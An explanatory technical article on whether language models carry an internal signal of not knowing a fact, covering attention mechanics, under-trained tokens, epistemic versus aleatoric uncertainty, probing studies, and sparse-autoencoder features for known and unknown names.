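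Suppose the scores are 0.5 and 0 for a subject that training hardly covered. Since $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, the weights are about 0.62 and 0.38. The head applies the same function with the same tables in both cases, but its output comes almost entirely from the name in the first case, while more than a third of it comes from "born" in the second.

The model applies the same function to every token, but the resulting states differ because training shaped the vectors that the function acts on. The early layers add far more stored information to the vectors for Obama's name than to those for Brenda Johnston's, and keys computed from that information can match a query about birthplaces.

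"In the same way" in premise 3 therefore has two meanings. The premise follows from premise 1 only if the phrase means "by the same procedure", but it supports the conclusion about ignorance only if the phrase means "through the same internal states". If applying the same function to every token did produce the same internal states, a transformer couldn't distinguish Paris from Rome either.

The toy numbers are invented, but theory and experiments give some support to the pattern. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) analyses a one-layer transformer and defines a measure of how well the model has learned a fact. It proves that such a model can attend to general words, such as those that indicate the type of question, instead of the specific name. Fine-tuning on poorly learned facts encourages this. Ferrando and colleagues found that full-sized models suppress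 attention to unknown names.

The feed-forward networks also respond differently to rare tokens, even though they apply the same weights to every token. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ranks neurons in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models by how much each one affects the prediction. For common tokens, influence falls smoothly down the ranking. For rare tokens, the 15 to 20 most influential neurons have far more effect than that trend would predict.

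None of this shows that a model uses the difference, or that the difference indicates whether a sentence is true. A false sentence that appeared thousands of times in the training data could also produce scores of 4 and 0. Weights of 0.62 and 0.38 don't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact, because an attention head might divide its weight this way when two words are both useful.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, describes creativity and hallucination, in the absence of outside calibration, as "mathematically indistinguishable processes". Yet it found that the model's perplexity, which is higher the less probability the model assigns a text, was 2.39 times as high for fabricated historical events as for real ones. The model's wording didn't reflect this difference. It used more expressions of uncertainty on questions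 it knew than on questions it didn't, because such expressions are a matter of style in classical texts.

### Rare tokens and rare names

Premise 2 is false for many individual tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and passes it to the first layer. Tokens that rarely appeared in training have unusual embeddings.

Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string can be common enough in the smaller collection to get its own token but hardly ever appear in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced another, the Swiss German word "Ostschwizertütsch", to a single file of solutions to a word game.

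Land and Bartolo developed two simple measures to find these tokens. Many models have separate tables for reading tokens and for scoring possible next tokens. In the reading table, the training text changes a token's embedding only if the token appears in it. Developers often also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, so the embedding of an unused token drifts towards zero, and a short embedding indicates that the token was unused. Some models use one table for both jobs. In these models, each training step pushes the embeddings of tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction, so Land and Bartolo compared each embedding with those of tokens they knew to be unused.

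OLMo is an open model with public training data, so the researchers could check the measures against how often each token actually appeared. The two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude. The researchers then gave the model prompts that should make it repeat a particular token, and counted a failure if the token's probability stayed below 1%. Testing the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens produced 191 failures, 175 of which were among the 2% of tokens that the measure had ranked as most suspicious. Across the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

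Embeddings also reflect less extreme differences in frequency. *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that embeddings in models of various sizes, including models for ordinary text and for code, represent how common a token is. Later layers could therefore detect a token's rarity from its embedding.

Having this information doesn't guarantee that a model will behave sensibly. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens. Some models produced a wrong string and then could not tell it from the one in the prompt. The problem persisted in 2025. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes asking GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

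The same post shows why a measure that works for one model can fail for another. In gpt-oss, about 936 tokens had very short embeddings, probably because they never appeared in training, but some other rare tokens had unusually long ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the tokens with long embeddings in GPT-2's scoring table are also rare. A researcher therefore has to work out what length means in each model. This problem doesn't arise for the model's later layers, because they are trained together with the embeddings.

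Most questions about obscure facts contain no under-trained tokens, so how the model splits names matters more. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with small pieces of text and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that often appear together in a sample of text. Rare names such as "Pietro Mennea" therefore stay in several pieces. The number of pieces in the input is a rough sign of how rare a name is, though it reflects the text used to build the vocabulary.

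It would not help with Brenda Johnston. "Brenda" and "Johnston" are both common names that a model has probably seen many times. Only the combination is rare, and nothing in the two embeddings indicates that. Premise 2 is right about such names, but only at the input. A difference can appear only after the early layers have combined the two words, and Cheang and colleagues found weaker subject representations for little-known subjects. A signal of ignorance can therefore first appear inside the network, even when the input contains none.

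### Whether softmax discards the amount of evidence

A stronger version of the argument is that match scores differ, but attention discards their overall level. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If there are two tokens and both score 4, both match the query well and each gets a weight of 0.5. If both score 0, neither matches well, but each still gets 0.5 because the weights have to sum to one.

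Attention on its own can't count identical vectors, because averaging three of them gives the same result as averaging five. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found that normalisation removed the count in small models, and that adding a token at the start of the text got around the problem. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that some distinct sequences lead to almost identical final states as they grow longer. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 to count the 1s in long sequences, its errors grew quickly, and "100" was by far its most common answer.

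Normalisation probably does not fully explain such failures in larger models. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared lists that five Llama and Qwen models could count with lists they failed to count, and found that the models spread their attention almost equally widely over both.

Ji, Song and Huang (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, apply the point about lost evidence to hallucination. They argue that softmax creates "Artificial Certainty" in every layer and that this builds up into confident false statements. Their replacement treats each match score as an amount of evidence. With $L$ tokens to attend to, it computes

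$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} + 1, \qquad \hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_m \alpha_{im}}, \qquad U_i = \frac{L}{\sum_m \alpha_{im}}.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible sets of attention weights. The stronger the evidence, the more the distribution concentrates around one set. The head uses the average weights $\hat{a}$ and outputs $U$ as its uncertainty. $U$ is 0.02 for two scores of 4 and 0.5 for two scores of 0.

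To test this, Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier on sequences that followed a fixed, noisy pattern. The average uncertainty in its final layer was 0.04 for sequences like those in training, 0.14 for random sequences and 0.20 for a different kind of random sequence that they call nonsense. The new attention took 4.4% longer to compute than ordinary attention when the model was running and 11.6% longer per training step.

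This shows that the new measure responds to unfamiliar input, but not that softmax had destroyed the information. The results include no comparable score for an ordinary transformer, and a probe on its hidden states might separate the same sequences. Recognising random sequences is much easier for a model than recognising that it never learned where Brenda Johnston was born. Ji and colleagues also state that their model makes fewer confident errors on unanswerable questions, but they give no figures.

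The new weights still sum to one. Two scores of 4 give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, as before, and so do two scores of 0, so the head passes on the same mixture of values either way. Only $U$ differs between the two cases. Ji and colleagues mainly use $U$ to decide whether to answer, and leave feeding it back into the network to future work.

Ordinary transformers can also preserve the amount of evidence through an attention sink. When a head has no good match, it can put most of its weight on the first token, whose value is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the hidden state. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must average the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. A single-layer softmax model can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token whenever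 there is no trigger. A version of attention whose weights needn't sum to one can do the task without a sink. Similar behaviour occurs in real models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia text.

The gpt-oss models have a built-in equivalent. Each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which lets it according to OpenAI pay no attention to any token. If the sink has score $b$ and a value of zero, the head's output becomes the ordinary output multiplied by

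$$g_i = \frac{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}{e^b + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

This factor rises with the total evidence, so the next layer receives a larger vector when something matched well. The table gives the results for four pairs of scores, with the sink's score set to 2.

| Match scores | Ordinary weights | Credal uncertainty $U$ | Output factor $g$ with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
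| 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The sink separates the last two rows about as clearly as the Credal Transformer does, and the difference is present in the vector the head passes on. So softmax attention doesn't have to discard information about the amount of evidence.

In very long prompts, competition from other tokens may still dilute attention to the relevant text in practice. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to pick the relevant document out of as many as 10,000. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's overall size barely changed. Individual attention heads still gave that document the top score more often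 than the model named it. An attention sink that took account of length barely helped. Making the scores sharper as the collection grew and restricting attention to fewer documents raised accuracy on one dataset from 0.2% to 20%, at a length of about a million tokens. A short question about a birthplace has far fewer tokens competing for attention, so this kind of dilution is unlikely to explain a wrong answer.

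A strong match in attention also doesn't show that the model knows a fact. Match scores measure how relevant the tokens in the prompt are to a head, while the fact has to come from the weights. Jang and colleagues' model failed to name capitals it had stored for countries seen in training. A head could match such a country's name strongly, and so indicate little uncertainty, just before the model gave the wrong capital.

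### What survives of the argument

The argument is right that no component of a standard transformer is designed to report ignorance. But training produced an attention head for apostrophes and a place to store facts about Iron Man without anyone designing them, so the lack of a designed component doesn't rule out a signal of ignorance.

Pretraining can teach a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, because doing so improves its predictions. Suppose the unknown people in the training text come equally from 100 cities. A model that gives each city a probability of 1% has an average loss of about 4.6 nats per person. A model that gives Portland 90% and divides the rest equally among the other cities has an average loss of about 6.8. But for Obama, giving Honolulu a high probability results in a lower loss than spreading the probability across cities.

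*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, reports the view that models of this type have no real metacognition, but it summarizes the experiments as showing that models can have some working ability to monitor themselves, with substantial gaps. Training determines whether a particular model has a signal of its own ignorance and whether its answers depend on that signal, so only experiments on trained models can settle these questions.

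## Not knowing and having several possible answers

A model may spread its probability over several words because it lacks a fact, or because several words would do equally well. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of 5%. The low probability is a warning, since there is one right answer (Sweden) and the model wasn't sure of it. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" after giving "lakes" 5%, the low probability isn't a concern, because "landscapes" or "cities" would also have been fine.

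Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much one knows, because several outcomes or wordings are possible. A signal of what a model doesn't know has to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Dividing the uncertainty

The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit when two answers each have probability 1/2.

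To divide the total, we need a set of hypotheses $\theta$ about how the answer comes about, with a probability for each. For a neural network, the hypotheses are different settings of its weights that fit the training data. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard formula for an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

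The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain on average if we learned the true hypothesis. The second term, called mutual information, is the epistemic part, the entropy that learning it would remove on average.

You have three coins. You know the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The third lands on one side 90% of the time, but you don't know which side.

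| Coin | Chance of heads | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two heads or two tails | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% biased, direction unknown | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

With the second coin, each hypothesis fully determines the outcome, so the average remaining entropy is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. Looking at the coin once would remove it. More data about the fair coin would never allow predictions better than 50% accurate.

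The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information could become available. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats uncertainty about the result of a coin the user has just flipped as aleatoric. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that can't see the coin, but the user can resolve it by looking. Similarly, Brenda Johnston's birthplace is a definite fact, but if nobody ever wrote it down, a model couldn't learn it from any amount of training text.

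The formula is also hard to apply because it needs a distribution over weights, and a language model has only one set of weights. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), there is no tractable way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several substitutes that researchers use, including training several small add-on modules and comparing their answers, and clarifying the question in several ways.

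Both parts of the total uncertainty can be close to zero even when the model's answer is wrong. If a model gives Chicago a 99% probability as Obama's birthplace and one other city the remaining 1%, the total is only about 0.08 bits, and neither part can be larger than that.

### What the output layer loses

All three coins lead to the same prediction, so the 50% alone is not enough to fill in the last two columns of the table. Some posts on AI forums apply this to language models. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a model that lacks a fact can only spread them over the candidates, as it should also do when several answers are acceptable. Yet the two cases call for different responses. If a user asks "Who won the final?", the model should ask which final, whereas a question about the price of flour at a particular market on a particular day calls for a search. The standard output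 has no separate channel to indicate which response is needed, and the generated text contains only the chosen token, not the reason the probability was spread over several.

This claim is narrower than the one about attention in the previous section. Its proponents say the limit is at the output layer and accept that the hidden states may still hold the distinction.

The coin example proves the claim if "output" means the probabilities of the candidate answers. The full list of probabilities contains much more information. Liang and colleagues explain that the final step discards the hidden state's overall size and any constant added to all the scores, but that the final table of weights is usually assumed to preserve the rest. If so, someone with all of Llama 3 8B's roughly 128,000 probabilities could in principle recover almost the whole hidden state. Two hidden states could both give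 "heads" and "tails" nearly 50% each but differ in the tiny probabilities they give to irrelevant words. Most of the information loss therefore occurs when someone reduces the list to a single entropy score, or when the model picks one token.

After the model picks a token, attention at later positions can still read the earlier positions' hidden states from every layer except the last. If those states contain a sign of ignorance, the model can use it several words later.

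### Labels from a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues were the first to test directly whether hidden states contain the distinction in ordinary text. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in a Wikipedia article, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. Where a small model was uncertain about a token, they measured the larger model's entropy. If that entropy was close to zero, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, since a better-informed model could predict the token. If the larger model was about as uncertain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as roughly aleatoric.

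In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was uncertain whether the first name of his supervisor, Max Born, was "Max", "Arnold" or "Albert". The 30-billion-parameter model was far more certain. The main experiments with LLaMA used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorised them.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the small model's hidden states to predict the labels. The two models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so a probe could have done well by detecting only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers trained separate probes for narrow ranges of that entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits. They also balanced the two classes by the preceding token because, for instance, both models are often uncertain after a full stop.

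The table gives AUROC for tokens in the 2 to 3 bit range. All the probes were trained only on Wikipedia text, and the last column shows the best result from the small model's entropy alone.

| Small model / larger model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy alone, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
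| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within this range, the small model's entropy barely separated the classes, while its hidden states separated them well. This is strong evidence that a transformer treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently somewhere in its computation. The probes also worked on other kinds of text, but clearly less well, especially for Pythia on code.

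These figures come from an easier version of the task that left out tokens between the two classes. Including those tokens lowered accuracy for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair from 85% to about 75%.

A bigger problem is that the labels can be wrong. Neither model is likely to know where Brenda Johnston was born, so both would be uncertain and the method would label a lack of knowledge as aleatoric. If the larger model has memorised a passage that could have continued in many ways, the method would make the opposite error and label aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid using a larger model by writing questions with one right answer, such as who wrote a given book, and reversed questions with many, such as naming a book by a given author. They couldn't produce a varied enough set or get the models to respond to it as expected.

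It's also unclear what the probes detected. They may have learned to recognise places where a name, date or technical term comes next, and such places occur in most kinds of text. That would be information about the question, not about the model's knowledge. It would still be useful in combination with the entropy, because when only one answer can be right, widely spread probabilities are a good sign that the model doesn't know it.

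### Evidence from newer models

More recent work has tested parts of the distinction on current models, mostly the aleatoric side. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared hidden states for ambiguous sentences with those for unambiguous rewrites, using models from several families, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and a small Gemma 4 model. They used the average difference between the two sets of states as a direction for each type of ambiguity. Adding this direction to a model's hidden state made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially when the sentence was ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it suggests that these directions influence the model's judgements and don't merely correlate with them. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) similarly found that a linear boundary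 separates the hidden states for clear and ambiguous medical questions.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of uncertainty. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they were ambiguous, incomplete or based on conflicting evidence, without naming the problem. They then converted the differences between the hidden states into words. The difference for ambiguity favoured "ambiguous", incompleteness favoured "cannot" and "unable", and conflicting evidence favoured "controversial". The model's internal state seems to reflect why it is uncertain. However, this was a preliminary check, and the incompleteness category covers missing information as well as missing knowledge, so it doesn't isolate facts that are absent from the weights.

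If models had one general signal of uncertainty, a probe trained to detect ambiguous questions should also detect questions the model can't answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* tested this with 1,000 questions labelled for ambiguity. These probes beat an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, but AUROC often fell, sometimes severely. The researchers also created ignorance artificially, by making the model unlearn facts or by randomly disabling parts of it. Probes trained on this artificial ignorance improved in 11 of 12 settings. These results suggest two different signals, though some of the difference may come from the training questions.

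### Training a model on pairs of answers

Probes need access to hidden states, but another approach recovers the distinction from the outputs by using two answers to the same question instead of one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare the model to a student who can peek at a classmate's answer. Peeking helps only if the student doesn't already know what there is to know. They therefore train a model on pairs of independent answers to each question, so it learns to predict the second answer after seeing the first.

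With the three coins, suppose the model sees that one flip came up heads. For the fair coin, its prediction for another flip of the same coin stays at 50%. For the coin with two identical sides it rises to 100%, and for the 90% coin it rises to 82%. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into an estimate of the epistemic part, here measured as a variance:

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

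Here $p(y)$ is the model's usual probability for answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability once the model has seen $y$ as the other answer. For heads, $V$ is 0 for the fair coin, 0.25 for the coin with identical sides and 0.16 for the 90% coin. The square roots, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, are the distances between the 50% prediction and each coin's true chance of heads. Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the average squared error of the prediction whenever the model's predictions about pairs are well calibrated.

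The ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$ is useful for longer answers. It is 1 when seeing the answer first doesn't make it more probable to the model, even if the answer is improbable because there are many ways to phrase it. To test the ratio, the researchers trained a 19-million-parameter transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct responses were randomly chosen true statements, for example that the digit is 6, that it is even, or that it is spelled "s-i-x". Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the theoretical limit calculated from the ratio. Filtering answers by the ratio also worked at least as well as filtering by the probability of the whole answer or by agreement among repeated answers. But the model occasionally produced ratios above 1, which are impossible for a calibrated model,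 and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

The method also did better than comparing several separately trained networks, a common substitute for the distribution over weights. On images that more than 50 people had labelled, with some disagreement, eight networks together estimated an average squared error of 0.014, but the real error was 0.053. On a harder version, their estimate stayed at 0.014 while the real error rose to 0.148. A network trained on pairs estimated 0.153 there, and its real error was 0.150. Separately trained networks can all miss the same pattern, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

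The main obstacle is that the method needs two independent answers to each question, which ordinary web text rarely provides. Pages about the same fact often copy one another, so a second page may add little independent evidence.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Researchers can also give a model one of its own answers as if it were outside evidence, which requires no new training. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate their version with invented probabilities. Given "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model might give Sweden 40%, Norway 40% and Europe 20%. The researcher completes the sentence with each answer in turn, puts the completed sentence before the original prompt, with a document separator between them, and runs the model again. After reading the sentence completed with "Sweden", the model might give Sweden 90% and the other two 5% each, which lowers its entropy from about 1.5 bits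 to 0.6. By contrast, "Sweden has beautiful" can be completed correctly in several ways, so reading "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" gives a model no reason to rule out "lakes". The method uses the lowest entropy among the repeated runs as its score.

They first showed that a small transformer can learn to behave this way. They trained it on coded yes-or-no questions. Some questions had a fixed answer, while others had a new random answer each time, and the first digit of each question indicated its type. For unfamiliar questions of both types, the model initially gave "yes" and "no" about equal probability. Adding an answer to the prompt, whether right or wrong, changed the model's prediction only for questions with fixed answers.

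The results with real text were modest. Using the same labels as before, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary entropy, but only 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter model. It failed on the Pythia models, scoring 0.53 or 0.54, apparently because they tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt. In one comparison, leaving out the marker between documents reduced AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

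Repeated prompting has a mathematical justification if a model updates on its earlier answer as an ideal reasoner would update on a real observation. The first answer then helps predict the second only through what it reveals about the true hypothesis, so the mutual information between the two answers is a lower bound on the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For the three coins, the mutual information is 0, 1 and 0.32 bits, and the epistemic parts are 0, 1 and 0.53 bits. But real models may not update this way. A model that copies whatever answer it is shown will appear ignorant even of facts it knows well, and one that ignores the answer will appear to have no epistemic uncertainty.

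### Where confidence comes from

A model's information about its own ignorance, if it has any, might come from a separate mechanism or from the attempt to recall the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues tested this in *SCIURus* (2025) with eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a probe on its last layer to predict the share of correct answers.

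They next used causal tracing. For a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they ran the model normally, then ran it again with the name erased by replacing its embeddings with zeros. They repeated the damaged run many times, each time restoring the original hidden state at one location. If recall and confidence depend on the same parts of the network, a location that recovers half of the correct answer's lost probability should also recover half of the probe's lost confidence.

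This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most of the cases analysed. The important locations were the early layers at the subject's name and later layers at the last position, which matches Geva and colleagues' account of recall. A second test switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Layers that affected accuracy also tended to affect the probe, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the same parts of the network as its answer.

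Some overlap is inevitable, because a model needs the name both to find the answer and to judge whether it knows the answer. Switching off whole layers also can't distinguish one shared mechanism from two separate ones in the same layer. Still, the results fit the idea that recall itself produces information about whether it is succeeding.

The probe estimates the chance of a correct answer, so the study doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The causal tracing also left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, which excluded most confident errors. Teplica and colleagues think that in some cases where the probe was confidently wrong, it may have been following the path that led to the model's wrong answer.

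## How models recognise familiar names

The early layers of a model add far more stored information to Obama's name than to Brenda Johnston's. Later layers could use that difference to detect whether the model has stored facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google. They found features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't. Changing these features changed whether the model answered questions or declined.

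### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than a hidden state has entries and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle the concepts. It approximates a hidden state $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

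Each direction $d_j$ is a list of numbers the same length as the hidden state, $a_j$ is the strength of that direction in this state, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the number of strengths above zero, so only a few directions are active in any one state. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it represents from the text that activates it. Their interpretation is a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the effect on the model.

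### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They tested the models on facts such as a player's birthplace, a film's director, a city's population or a song's album. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out names with exactly one right answer. Some of these labels are wrong, since a model may guess a song's genre correctly, or know a lot about a player but not the tested facts.

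The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown names that activate feature $j$. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives the score used to find features for unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the early layers add information to the name's representation before attention reads from it.

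Features in the early layers tended to work for only some types of name. To find general ones, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the highest-ranked. The resulting "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the "unknown" feature must be responding to the combination.

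A person would probably read "Michael Joordan" as a misspelling of a famous name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that newer models, when asked directly, can do the same with slightly misspelled names of public figures. The feature in Gemma 2 2B seems instead to respond to the name as written.

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff and included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B among the models tested. The table shows how often each feature was active.

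| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Song titles often reuse common phrases or older titles, which may make them look familiar.

Another possible explanation is that the features merely track how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easy to predict from its beginning. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features with token probabilities in ordinary web text and found correlations of 0.067 or less. For the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B, this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation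 between predictability and whether the feature is active would be only about 0.08. The "unknown" feature in the same model showed no correlation, although the tokens that activated "unknown" features were somewhat less predictable than average. Predictability may therefore explain part of the pattern.

### Changing the features

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

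$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. They chose $\alpha$ so that the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. Then they asked the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals, meaning replies that it lacked the information.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of name. It could make the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the model with the strengthened "known" feature invented an answer.

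Adding this much of the feature could have effects it never has in normal use, so removing it is a better test. When the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature, refusals dropped sharply, so the model's ordinary refusals seem to depend on the feature.

The strength of the steering also mattered. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. With $\alpha$ at 200 or 300 it responded that it didn't have the information, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama strengthening the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals.

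Google trained these autoencoders on the pretrained versions of Gemma 2, but the features they revealed also affected refusals in the chat versions. So pretraining seems to produce the signal, and post-training teaches the model to refuse in response to it.

The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, one attention head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 fetch attributes from names. They raise the scores of words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature at a known name, the heads attended less to that name, and strengthening the "known" feature at an unknown name had the opposite effect.

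Steering probably lowers attention by changing the name's key so that it matches the head's query less well. Less of the stored information then reaches the position where the model produces its answer. The researchers compared this effect with that of ten random features. The "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of them in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the feature with the second-best separation score lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten, so the feature that separates names best isn't always the one that has this effect.

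The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this preference only slightly.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. The researchers broke the model's computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt.

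They compared Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. When it simply had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The same question about Jordan got the answer "Basketball". The researchers explain the difference as follows:

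1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, whatever its subject.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.

This kind of default makes sense because a model can learn to respond to names it has seen often, but it can't learn a separate feature for every name it has never seen.

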